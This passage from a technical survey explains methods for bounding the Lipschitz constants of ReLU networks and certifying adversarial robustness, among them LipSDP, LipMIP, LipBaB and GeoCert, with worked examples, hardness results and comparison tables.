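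$$L \le \|W^{(H)}E^{(H-1)}\|\cdot\|E^{(H-1)}W^{(H-1)}E^{(H-2)}\|\cdots\|E^{(1)}W^{(1)}\|.$$

To compute the bound, one deletes the row that produces each always-off neuron's input and the column that multiplies its output, then multiplies the norms of the reduced matrices.

This local product never exceeds the global one, because deleting rows or columns cannot increase the spectral norm of any factor. If adding a row $z$ to $A$ gives $A'$, then $A'^\top A' = A^\top A + z^\top z$. Since $z^\top z$ is positive semidefinite, the largest eigenvalue of $A'^\top A'$ is at least that of $A^\top A$. The spectral norm is the square root of this eigenvalue, so removing $z$ cannot increase it. The same argument applied to the transposes proves the result for columns.

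In the example, neuron 3 is off throughout a ball of radius 0.6 in either norm. Deleting it leaves a first matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and a last matrix with the single row $(1,-1)$.

| Bound on the slope | l-infinity | Certified radius | l2 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global product | 8 | 0.125 | 4.90 | 0.204 |
| Exact global constant | 4 | 0.25 | 3.16 | 0.316 |
| Local product | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
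| Exact local constant | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

For l2, the local product is exact and certifies the true radius. The two remaining rows of the first matrix are perpendicular and equally long, so the first layer stretches every direction by $\sqrt2$, including the one that the second layer then stretches most. For l-infinity, the local product is still computed as if both neurons could change by 2 at once, which no perturbation of size 1 achieves.

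Huang and colleagues point out that deleting neurons lowers a norm substantially only if the deleted rows and columns line up with the direction of greatest stretch. In the example, deleting neuron 2 instead of neuron 3 would leave the first layer's spectral norm at 2. On a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers and ordinary training, the global product was 1.52 billion and the local product was 481 million, about a third as large. Even with the local product, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about 0.00000001. The method was designed for use during training, when the network can learn to keep more neurons constant.

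### Separating the neurons that stay on

The local product treats always-on neurons as if they could switch. With two hidden layers, one can instead split each activation pattern into a fixed part $O$ for the always-on neurons and a part for the unstable ones, which the diagonal matrix $U$ selects. Multiplying out and applying the triangle inequality gives

$$\begin{aligned} L \le{}& \|W^{(3)}O^{(2)}W^{(2)}O^{(1)}W^{(1)}\| + \|W^{(3)}O^{(2)}W^{(2)}U^{(1)}\|\,\|U^{(1)}W^{(1)}\| \\ &+ \|W^{(3)}U^{(2)}\|\,\|U^{(2)}W^{(2)}O^{(1)}W^{(1)}\| + \|W^{(3)}U^{(2)}\|\,\|U^{(2)}W^{(2)}U^{(1)}\|\,\|U^{(1)}W^{(1)}\|. \end{aligned}$$

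The first term multiplies the matrices together before taking the norm, so misalignment between them does not loosen it. If no neuron is unstable, the other terms vanish and the bound equals the exact slope norm.

With unstable neurons, though, the sum can exceed even the global product. An example is $g = \max(x_1,0) + \max(x_2,0)$, where the first neuron is always on and the second is unstable. The global product for l2 is $1\times\sqrt2$, which is also the exact constant. The separated form gives $1 + 1 = 2$, because it adds the two neurons' contributions as if they pointed in the same direction. The number of terms also doubles with every hidden layer. The separated form is therefore mainly useful for small balls, where few neurons are unstable, with the local product as a fallback.

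### Measuring changes from the centre only

The certificate lemma compares every perturbed input with $x$ itself. It never compares two perturbed inputs with each other. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, take advantage of this by defining their constant as

$$L(x_0, R) = \sup_{0<\|x-x_0\|_2 \le R}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x_0)\|_2}{\|x-x_0\|_2}.$$

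It is never larger than the local Lipschitz constant used so far, and it is enough to certify $x_0$. But it does not bound the slope in the ball, so it cannot certify the neighbours of $x_0$.

The difference matters for neurons that are off at the centre. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −1 at $x_0$ and can rise to at most 0.5 in the ball. Its slope reaches 1 once it is on. But measured from the centre, a rise of 1.5 in its input raises its output by only 0.5, a ratio of $1/3$, and smaller rises give smaller ratios. In general, with pre-activation $y_0$ at the centre and upper limit $\bar y$ in the ball, the ratio is at most

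$$r = \frac{\max(\bar y,0)-\max(y_0,0)}{\bar y-y_0}.$$

This ratio is 1 for a neuron that is on at the centre, 0 for one that is always off, and a fraction for one that is off at the centre but may switch on. The layer's constant is at most $\|R_l\,W^{(l)}E^{(l-1)}\|$, where $R_l$ is the diagonal matrix of these ratios for layer $l$. The upper limits come from multiplying the Euclidean length of each neuron's remaining weights by the radius of the ball at that layer. That radius starts at $R$ and is multiplied by each layer's bound. The product of the layer bounds then bounds the whole network's constant, because each layer maps the centre of its ball to the centre of the next.

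For the one-neuron margin $1 - 10\max(x-1,0)$ and a ball of radius 1.05 around $x=0$, the slope bound is 10, so the lemma certified a radius of only 0.1. The neuron's pre-activation is −1 at the centre and at most 0.05 in the ball, so this method has $r = 0.05/1.05$ and a constant of about 0.48. Since $1.05 \times 0.48$ is well below the margin of 1, the method certifies the whole ball. It does the same for every radius below 1.1, the true radius. RecurJac gets this result by integrating over many balls, whereas this method needs only one.

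In the three-neuron example, the ratios reduce the jump that occurs when neuron 3 becomes unstable, at an l2 radius of 1.06. At radius 1.2, the local product is back up to 4.90, but Avant and Morgansen's bound is 3.49 because neuron 3 has a ratio of only 0.116. The rest of the increase comes from the last layer, where the neuron's weight counts in full again.

An earlier version of the bound, in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (Avant and Morgansen, 2020), used a series of nested balls. Each smaller ball allows fewer neurons to be on, so each has its own reduced matrix, and the bound is a weighted average of the matrices' norms. The newer bound averages the matrices first and takes the norm once. With the same upper limits, it is never looser than the older bound, by the triangle inequality, and it takes less computation.

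### Pooling layers and large networks

Max-pooling layers, which slide a window over their input, need their own Lipschitz constant. Avant and Morgansen point out that this constant is 1 only if the windows do not overlap. If one input lies in $n$ windows and is the largest value in all of them, a change in it appears $n$ times in the output, so the constant is $\sqrt n$. For a square window of width $k$ that moves in steps of $s$, $n$ can be as large as $\lceil k/s\rceil^2$. A layer with windows of width 3 and steps of 2 therefore has a constant of 2. AlexNet has three such layers, so using 1 for each would make the product of the layer constants too small by a factor of 8, and it would not be a valid bound.

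The weight matrices of large convolutional layers do not fit in memory, so Avant and Morgansen obtain the rows in batches by applying the transposed convolution to unit vectors. They compute norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so if it stops early, the result is slightly too small. In the 2020 paper, they ran 100 iterations and checked the results against exact values on smaller layers, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the error is small.

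The tests covered four networks, with one image for each. Computing a bound for a single ball took 0.1 seconds for a small MNIST network, one second for a CIFAR-10 network, 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 16 layers of weights. For large layers, most of the time was spent computing the upper limits, which require every row of the matrix. Finding the best certificate requires bounds for several balls, so trying ten radii for one VGG-16 image would take almost nine hours.

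On MNIST, the certified l2 radius rose from 0.00051 with the global product to 0.052. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.00039 to 0.0042. Avant and Morgansen also report large improvements for AlexNet and VGG-16. All the bounds approached the global product as the balls grew. The certified radii are still far smaller than the distances at which attacks succeed. The better of two gradient attacks changed the CIFAR-10 prediction at a distance of 2.6, about 600 times the certified radius.

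On the same networks, SeqLip returned 72,000 for the MNIST network and 174 million for AlexNet, and was stopped after 48 hours on VGG-16.

### Semidefinite bounds

The methods above reduce each layer to a few numbers before they combine layers. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps all the weight matrices in a single optimization problem. It starts from what a ReLU can do to a difference between two inputs. If a neuron's pre-activation changes by $\Delta z$, its output changes by some $\Delta h$ between 0 and $\Delta z$. One quadratic inequality expresses this for either sign of $\Delta z$:

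$$\Delta h\,(\Delta z - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

Consider a network with one hidden layer, first matrix $W$ and output weights $w$. LipSDP looks for a number $t$ and multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

$$t\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2 - (w\cdot\Delta h)^2 - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta h_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta h_i) \;\ge\; 0, \qquad \Delta z = W\Delta x,$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, including those that no ReLU could produce together. In the real network the sum is never negative, so $|w\cdot\Delta h| \le \sqrt t\,\|\Delta x\|_2$, and $\sqrt t$ is a Lipschitz bound. The left side is a quadratic form, and it is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The matrix depends linearly on $t$ and the $\lambda_i$, so finding the smallest $t$ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle.

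For the three-neuron example, the multipliers 5, 10 and 10 satisfy the condition with $t = 10$. The bound is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, which is the exact global constant, while the product of norms gives 4.90. The program gives a tighter bound because it accounts for which hidden changes a given $\Delta x$ can cause at the same time.

LipSDP originally included a variant with multipliers that couple pairs of neurons. It relied on the false claim that $\Delta h_i-\Delta h_j$ always lies between 0 and $\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j$. For example, if neuron $i$'s input rises from 0 to 1 and neuron $j$'s from −2 to 0, the outputs change by 1 and 0, so their difference is 1, while the difference between the input changes is −1. The corresponding claim holds for the values of two neurons at a single input, because both lie on the same ReLU curve, but it can fail for changes because the neurons may be on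 different parts of that curve. The coupled variant can therefore return a Lipschitz bound that is too small, and later work uses one multiplier per neuron or one per layer.

The uncoupled versions of LipSDP still give valid bounds. They use fewer multipliers, which leaves fewer ways to satisfy the condition, so the smallest $t$ cannot decrease. Avant and Morgansen object that LipSDP has to be relaxed for larger networks and that this invalidates its guarantee, but the objection is wrong for these versions. The main obstacle is network size. When Avant and Morgansen applied LipSDP to their own networks, it gave a bound of 67,000 on the MNIST network but ran out of memory on the larger ones.

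### Local limits in the semidefinite program

LipSDP covers all inputs, so it allows every neuron any slope from 0 to 1. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, give each neuron its own limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and replace the inequality by

$$(\Delta h - \alpha\,\Delta z)(\beta\,\Delta z - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

The slope limits are $\alpha=\beta=0$ for a ReLU that is always off and $\alpha=\beta=1$ for one that is always on, while an unstable ReLU keeps the full range from 0 to 1. Narrower limits provably never make the optimal bound worse. The constraint holds for any two points in the ball, so the result bounds the slope throughout the ball, unlike Avant and Morgansen's constant.

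For smooth activations, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are limits on the derivative, as in RecurJac. The paper defines them correctly, but some of its printed formulas for particular activations are wrong. For tanh, the printed upper limit is the derivative at whichever end of the range is closer to zero. On the range $[-1,2]$, this gives 0.42, but the derivative at zero is 1. For ELU, which equals $\gamma(e^x-1)$ below zero, the printed lower limit is $\gamma$, but the derivative there is $\gamma e^x$, which is smaller. A program that used these formulas could return a bound that is too small.

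### Solving one layer at a time

A deep network leads to one large matrix condition, and the cost of solving it rises steeply with depth. In this matrix, however, each layer's block connects only to the blocks next to it. Xu and Sivaranjani use this structure to replace the large condition with an equivalent chain of small ones. Their algorithm passes a matrix $M_l$ from layer to layer, which they call the messenger matrix. It has a simple meaning: whatever the perturbation $\Delta x$, the resulting change $\Delta h^{(l)}$ in the outputs of layer $l$ satisfies

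$$\Delta h^{(l)\top} M_l\,\Delta h^{(l)} \;\le\; \|\Delta x\|_2^2.$$

The possible changes thus lie in an ellipsoid, which records how far the outputs can move in each direction. A spectral norm would allow the same distance in every direction. The algorithm starts with $M_0 = I$ and takes four steps at each hidden layer:

1. For each neuron with weights $w$, compute $\sqrt{w\,M_{l-1}^{-1}w^\top}$, which bounds how fast its pre-activation can change with the input.
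2. Multiply this by the ball's radius to get a range around the neuron's value at the centre.
3. Read off the slope limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the range.
4. Choose the multipliers and compute $M_l$.

After the last hidden layer, the bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^{(H)}M_{H-1}^{-1}W^{(H)\top}$. The same calculation also gives the pre-activation limits, so they don't need a separate method.

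The chain of conditions is equivalent to the single large condition, but the algorithm does not solve the chain jointly. It fixes each layer's multipliers using only the next weight matrix, so the resulting bound can be looser than the best bound for the whole network. The bound is still valid for any multipliers that satisfy the conditions.

The method has three versions. Acc, the most accurate, solves a small semidefinite program per layer with a separate multiplier for every neuron. Fast uses one multiplier per layer. CF computes that multiplier with a closed formula and needs no solver, but to get the formula it lowers every positive $\alpha$ to zero. In a ReLU network, CF therefore treats always-on neurons as unstable and benefits only from knowing which neurons are always off, which is the same information that Huang and colleagues use.

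Numerical solvers can also fail when $\alpha=\beta$ for some neurons, because the multipliers for those neurons can grow without limit. Xu and Sivaranjani compute these multipliers separately, check that each solution satisfies its matrix condition, and use a simpler version if it does not.

### How tight and how fast is it?

Xu and Sivaranjani first compared 13 algorithms on random ReLU networks with 5 inputs, 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer, using a ball of radius 1 and a ten-minute limit. Acc and LipSDP gave some of the tightest bounds. SeqLip failed to finish on a network with only five layers of 40 neurons. LipSDP's running time rose rapidly with depth, while those of Acc and Fast grew linearly, and CF took almost no time.

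LipSDP exceeded the one-hour limit on random ELU networks with 30 to 70 layers and 60 to 120 neurons per layer, so Xu and Sivaranjani split the networks into blocks of ten layers, bounded each block with LipSDP and multiplied the results. Even so, LipSDP with a multiplier per neuron was about as tight as Acc in most cases and took about as long, though it used three processor cores and Acc used one. In a few cases, Acc's bound was smaller by a factor of more than ten million, and once by more than a billion. Xu and Sivaranjani attribute this to networks that happen to be nearly flat inside the ball. Acc's bound is local and LipSDP's is global, so these factors show how much the slope varies between inputs, but they are little evidence of which program is more accurate on the same ball.

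One test isolates the effect of local limits by shrinking the ball. The network had 30 layers of 128 leaky-ReLU neurons, a product of norms of about 31 billion, and a slope norm of 0.0015 at the centre. As the radius fell from 5 to $1/3125$, the bounds dropped by many orders of magnitude, most sharply at $1/25$ for Acc and $1/125$ for Fast. For small enough balls, both bounds came close to the slope norm at the centre, which no valid bound can go below. This happens because every neuron is stable in a small enough ball, so the algorithm can multiply the matrices together exactly.

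There is less evidence on certificates for trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, adding a penalty on the slope. The network's product of norms was 236, so a margin of 10 would certify an l2 radius of 0.03. They ran Fast on 20 images, with balls of radius $1/2$ down to $1/256$, and used the shortcut for whole score vectors. The average certified radius was 6.14 times the average from the product of norms. This gain is much smaller than on the deep random networks, where the product becomes looser over more layers. The method so far covers only fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional ones to future work. For a network the size of VGG-16, products of reduced norms are still more practical, although they are looser.

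## Can the exact answer be computed, and how far off are the bounds?

Measuring how loose a Lipschitz bound is requires the exact constant. No known algorithm computes it quickly for every network, and several proofs show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist. But exact methods work on networks with up to about a hundred hidden neurons, and their results show how loose the faster bounds are on those networks.

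### What the hardness results rule out

In 2018, Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the exact global Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. An efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

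For l-infinity, Max-Cut shows where the difficulty comes from. The problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Take a network with one input per vertex and two neurons per edge:

$$g(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} \big(\max(x_i-x_j,0) + \max(x_j-x_i,0)\big) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} |x_i-x_j|.$$

By the triangle inequality, $|g(y)-g(z)| \le g(y-z)$, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $g$ on the cube where every $|x_i| \le 1$. Since $g$ is convex, it is largest at a corner, where each input is $+1$ or $-1$. An edge contributes 2 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. The Lipschitz constant is therefore twice the size of the largest cut.

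This rules out an efficient exact algorithm but not good approximations. Dividing the vertices at random cuts each edge with probability $1/2$, so some cut contains at least half the edges. For this network, Fast-Lip's bound around the origin is twice the number of edges, which is at most double the exact constant. For a triangle, the bound is 6 and the exact constant is 4.

With a second hidden layer, even a rough approximation becomes hard. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no efficient algorithm can approximate the l1 or l-infinity Lipschitz constant of every network with $n$ inputs to within a factor of $n^{1-c}$, for any $c > 0$. The hypothesis says that 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time in the worst case.

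Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The network again has one input per vertex. Its first hidden layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1, which gives $\psi(x_i)$. The second has one neuron per vertex, with pre-activation

$$z_i = \psi(x_i) - \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} \psi(x_j) - (k_i + 1 - \varepsilon),$$

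where $k_i$ is the number of neighbours. Neuron $i$ is on only if $x_i$ is close to 1 and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1, so two neighbouring vertices never have their neurons on together. The output weight $1/(k_i+1)$ lets each active neuron add at most 1 to the l1 norm of the slope, and the contributions never cancel. The largest slope norm therefore equals the size of the largest independent set, which is notoriously hard to approximate.

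A later paper, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), proves a stronger result with a simpler idea. It is hard to decide whether certain networks with one hidden layer ever have a positive output. Passing the output through one more ReLU produces a network that is zero everywhere if the original output is never positive, and has a non-zero slope somewhere if it is. Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor, however large, would distinguish these two cases, so it is also hard.

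The problem remains difficult even with few inputs. A network with $k$ inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ neurons has at most on the order of $n^k$ regions, so for fixed $k$ they can be listed in polynomial time. But the same paper turns the search for a clique of $k$ vertices into a Lipschitz problem with about $k$ inputs. Under standard assumptions, the exponent of $n$ in the running time must therefore grow with $k$.

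These results all concern the slope, but Weng and colleagues proved a similar one for the true radius by a reduction from Set-Cover. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the true l1 radius of every network with $n$ neurons within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9. This limit applies to every efficient certification method, including those that never compute a slope.

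The proofs are about worst cases and use networks built to encode hard computational problems. They show that any fast, sound method must be very loose on some networks. Only measurements can show whether such methods are also loose on trained networks.

### LipMIP

LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, expresses the whole slope calculation as a mixed-integer program, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Commercial solvers handle many such programs well, but the worst case takes exponential time.

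Each unstable neuron gets a binary variable $a$, its switch. If its pre-activation $z$ lies in $[l,u]$, the inequalities

$$l\,(1-a) \;\le\; z \;\le\; u\,a$$

force $z$ to be at least 0 when $a=1$ and at most 0 when $a=0$. (The paper's appendix prints a different pair, which wrongly excludes every pre-activation between −1 and 0.) The backward pass multiplies the switch by a slope entry $s$ from the layer above. For $s$ in $[p,q]$ with $p \le 0 \le q$, four inequalities express the product $y = a\,s$:

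$$p\,a \le y \le q\,a, \qquad s - q\,(1-a) \;\le\; y \;\le\; s - p\,(1-a).$$

With $a=0$ the first pair of inequalities gives $y=0$, and with $a=1$ the second pair gives $y=s$. The forward pass uses the same four inequalities to turn $z$ into the neuron's output. Each entry of unknown sign needs one more binary variable to encode its absolute value in the l1 norm. The limits $p$ and $q$ come from Fast-Lip.

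The program is exact for two reasons. It maximizes the norm of the whole slope, so it cannot combine entries from different slopes. It also uses the same switches in the forward and backward passes, so every pattern it allows belongs to an actual input. In the three-neuron example at radius 0.6, Fast-Lip's bound is 3, while LipMIP returns the exact constant, 2, and so certifies the true radius of 0.5. At radius 0.8, Fast-Lip gives 5 and LipMIP gives 4.

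LipMIP works for l1 and l-infinity perturbations, where linear inequalities can express the norm of the slope. It also requires the network to be in general position, which excludes spurious slopes.

Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. The solver first lets every switch take any value from 0 to 1. This enlarges the set of allowed solutions, so the maximum of the resulting linear program is an upper bound, which Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP. The solver then fixes switches case by case, and the largest bound among the open cases is valid at every stage. The best complete solution found so far gives a lower bound, and the gap between the two bounds is the largest the error could be.

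Stopping the exact solver early saves little time if the error must be small. On random networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the solver took 363 seconds on average to compute the exact constant. It took 133 seconds to guarantee an error of at most 100%, and 356 seconds to guarantee at most 10%. LipLP took only 0.02 seconds, but its bound was 462% too high. On networks trained on synthetic data, the solver took 51 seconds to reach the 10% guarantee and 60 seconds to compute the exact constant.

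Jordan and Dimakis avoid solving a separate program for each rival class by letting the solver choose the rival as part of the maximization. With 100 classes, this cut the average time from 98 seconds to 6. The certificate may be smaller, because the single program uses the steepest rival's slope for every rival.

### How far off are the faster bounds?

Jordan and Dimakis used exact constants to measure the error of other methods for l-infinity perturbations. They trained 20 networks to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and tested 20 balls of radius 0.1 per network. They also trained 20 networks on synthetic data with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons, and computed the constant over the entire unit cube. The table gives average errors relative to the exact constant.

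| Method | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic data | Time, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope at 1,000 random points | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
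| Product of norms | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

On the digits, Fast-Lip does well for a method that takes two milliseconds. Its slope bound is 63% too high, which reduces the quotient $m/L$ to 61% of what the exact constant would give. CLEVER underestimates the constant by 37% on average, which is unsafe because it would make the quotient about 59% too large. Although CLEVER uses 512,000 samples and a fitted curve, its estimate is only slightly closer to the exact constant than the largest slope at 1,000 random points.

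On the synthetic data, LipSDP goes from well behind Fast-Lip to well ahead of it, probably because the region is larger. Far more neurons can switch over the whole unit cube than in a small ball, so Fast-Lip's local information helps little, and LipSDP loses little by covering all inputs.

The comparison also puts the global methods at a disadvantage. LipSDP, SeqLip and the product of norms all use the l2 norm, so Jordan and Dimakis multiplied their results by the square root of the number of inputs, using the inequality $\|v\|_1 \le \sqrt d\,\|v\|_2$. This factor is 28 for the digits and about 3.2 for the synthetic data. The inequality is exact only if all entries of the slope have the same size, which is unlikely for images whose border pixels carry no information. In another test, with l1 perturbations, LipSDP's error on the digits was about 16,000%. Jordan and Dimakis report using the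 same factor there, but the l1 case doesn't need one because a vector's largest entry never exceeds its l2 norm.

LipSDP's figures may also be too low, because Jordan and Dimakis used the unsound variant that couples pairs of neurons. The sound variants would have errors at least as large as those in the table.

The fast methods' errors are likely to be worse on large networks than in the table, which uses networks with 60 hidden neurons. Jordan and Dimakis found that these errors grew with training and with width, although the exact constant rose only slightly with width. Nobody can say how much worse the errors are on large networks, because there is no exact constant to compare with. The centres of the balls were also random, and slopes around real digits may behave differently.

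Small networks are enough to test soundness, because a single case where a supposed upper bound falls below the exact constant shows that the method is unsound, whatever the size of the network.

### LipBaB

LipMIP does not cover l2. Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, compute the exact constant for any $\ell_p$ norm by branch and bound. For each case, the algorithm bounds every entry of the slope much as Fast-Lip does, working from the input towards the output. It always splits the case with the highest bound, in four steps:

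1. Find the first layer that still has an unstable neuron. All neurons below it have fixed states, so its pre-activation is a linear function of the input.
2. Split the case into the inputs that switch this neuron on and those that switch it off.
3. Use linear programming to discard a half that contains no inputs, and to check whether the new constraint also fixes other neurons.
4. Compute a new slope bound for each remaining half.

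A case with no unstable neurons left is a single region, and its slope norm is exact. The search ends once no open case has a bound above the largest exact norm found.

In the three-neuron example at radius 0.8, the initial bound for l-infinity is 5. The algorithm splits on neuron 1. If neuron 1 is off, $x_1+x_2$ is negative, which happens only near the lower left corner of the ball. Neurons 2 and 3 are always on there, so this is a single region with slope $(-3,-1)$ and norm 4. If neuron 1 is on, the bound is also 4. One split therefore proves that the constant is exactly 4.

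LipBaB is exact because it uses linear programs to check that every case contains an input. The splitting method of Shi and colleagues leaves the other neurons' limits unchanged, so it may keep activation patterns that no input produces. If $p$ regions meet the ball, LipBaB's search creates at most $2p-1$ cases, and usually far fewer because it doesn't have to split cases with low bounds.

Bhowmick and colleagues tested networks with up to 90 hidden neurons. Their largest had 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 neurons and three outputs, and they computed its local Lipschitz constant over a cube of side 0.1. For l-infinity, they had a first bound of 272 after 0.2 seconds, a bound of 63 after 19 seconds, and the exact value, 39.1, after 60 seconds. For l2, the bound fell from 140 to the exact value, 19.5, in 79 seconds. The initial bounds were about seven times too high, even on this fairly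 small region.

Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, extends the algorithm to any network built from continuous piecewise linear functions. Besides ReLU and max-pooling, these include MaxMin, which sorts neurons in pairs and is popular in networks that keep their Lipschitz constant small by design. ExLipBaB reproduced Bhowmick and colleagues' constants to more than ten decimal places. Splittgerber then computed exact global constants for l2 on ReLU networks trained on small tables of data:

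| Data and layer sizes | Product of norms | LipSDP, coupled neurons | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Wine quality, 11-12-12-1 | 5.86 | 1.30 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Bike sharing, 13-20-16-8-3 | 30,848 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |

On the wine and bike-sharing networks, the coupled variant of LipSDP returned values 25% and 45% below the exact constant. Splittgerber calls the wine result implausible, and the variant's false assumption about pairs of neurons is a likely explanation. The sound variant, with one multiplier per neuron, gave a bound of 1.84 on the wine network, 6% above the exact constant. Semidefinite bounds can therefore be quite tight for l2, at least on small networks.

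Running time depends on more than the number of neurons. The bike-sharing network has 44 hidden neurons, fewer than the 60 in Jordan and Dimakis's digit networks, but computing its global constant took almost 11 hours. With MaxMin in place of ReLU, the calculation had not finished after 24 hours. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons, trained on the wine data, it had not finished after 12 hours.

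Local constants are much cheaper, because fewer regions meet a small ball. Splittgerber measured this on a MaxMin version of the wine network with 24 neurons per hidden layer, using cubes centred on the origin:

| Inputs between | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 s |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 and 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 and 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| All inputs | 4.23 | 377 s |

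Computing the Lipschitz constant on the smallest cube takes about one seventy-fifth of the time needed for the global constant. The local constant is only 22% lower, so working locally mainly saves time for this network. Splittgerber does not expect branch and bound to scale beyond the smallest convolutional networks unless it uses their structure.

### Finding the true radius region by region

Even an exact Lipschitz constant may certify less than the true radius. Some exact methods therefore search directly for the nearest decision boundary instead of bounding the slope. GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis introduced in 2019, searches past the nearest edge, where the one-region certificate stops, and into the regions beyond.

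GeoCert keeps a list of the faces that separate explored regions from unexplored ones, sorted by their distance from the input. It repeatedly crosses the nearest face, looks for a decision boundary in the new region, and adds that region's other faces to the list. Because the network is linear in each region, the distances to faces and decision boundaries can be found by solving convex programs. The search ends when the nearest remaining face is farther away than the nearest decision boundary found, and the distance to that boundary is the true radius. If the user only needs to certify a given radius, the search can stop once it reaches that radius.

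In the three-neuron example, GeoCert starts in the region of $x_0$ and finds a decision boundary at distance 0.5. The face where neuron 2 switches is closer, at distance 0.25, so GeoCert must also search the region behind that face. The decision boundary there is farther away, at distance 1. All remaining faces are at least 0.75 away, so searching two regions is enough to prove that the true radius is 0.5.

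A variant of GeoCert adds a Lipschitz bound $L$ on the margin to the search. If the margin at a point $v$ is $m(v)$, any path from $x$ through $v$ to the decision boundary has length at least $\|v-x\| + m(v)/L$. The search sorts faces by this sum instead of by distance alone, so it can put off faces where the margin is still large.

Fast Geometric Projections, a method that Fromherz and colleagues published in 2021, avoids convex programs. It measures the distance to the whole plane that contains a face, using a simple formula that a graphics processor can evaluate for many planes at once. The plane is never farther away than the face, so the search misses no region within the radius, but it may visit some regions outside it. In the example, the second region ends at the line $x_1+x_2=0$, which is 1.06 away from $x_0$ in l2, but the part of the line that borders the region is 1.12 away. For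 the same reason, the method can find a decision plane within the radius without establishing whether the relevant part of it is that close, and then it may be unable to decide whether the network is robust within that radius.

Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, reduce the work by using the order of the layers. The first layer's neurons divide the input space into large regions, and each later layer divides these further. Their algorithm, LayerCert, searches the large regions in order of distance and subdivides one only when the search reaches it. The convex programs for the large regions use only the first layer's constraints, and each result applies to all the smaller regions inside. Lim and colleagues prove that the basic version never solves more convex programs than GeoCert, and that each program's constraints are a subset of those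 in a corresponding GeoCert program. The proof assumes that no region lies at exactly the true radius.

The hierarchy also makes it possible to use fast bounds inside an exact search. If interval arithmetic shows that a large region contains no decision boundary within the radius, LayerCert discards it with everything inside. It can also use a linear lower limit on the margin from CROWN to skip the first part of the search. In the example, with a ball of radius 0.6, one such limit is

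$$g(x) \ge 0.292\,x_1 + 1.708\,x_2 - 0.496.$$

At $x_0$ the right-hand side is 0.65, and its coefficients have l1 norm 2. No decision boundary can be closer to $x_0$ than $0.65/2 = 0.325$, so the search can start at that distance.

Lim and colleagues compared LayerCert with GeoCert on 12 networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. These networks are about as small as those in the LipMIP comparison. The test used 100 images, l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, one processor core and a limit of 30 minutes per image. The fastest method was always a version of LayerCert that used interval arithmetic, CROWN or both. But on the network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, every method ran out of time on at least one image.

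Exact radii also show how much the fast certificates underestimate robustness. Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip with Reluplex, an older exact verifier that splits on neurons. On small networks, the true l-infinity radius was two to three times the certified one, and the two fast methods ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

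## Where are the certificates loose?

The certificate lemma divides a margin by a slope bound. Running the network gives the exact margin, so a certificate can be smaller than the true radius for only two reasons. The slope bound can be too high, or the division can underestimate the radius even when the slope bound is exact.

### How the slope bound gets too large

Errors begin with the pre-activation bounds, because every later step depends on which neurons they prove stable. Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives $4t+4$, while another path through the network subtracts $4t$, so that the margin is

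$$M(t) = \max(4t+4,\,0) - 4t - 3.$$

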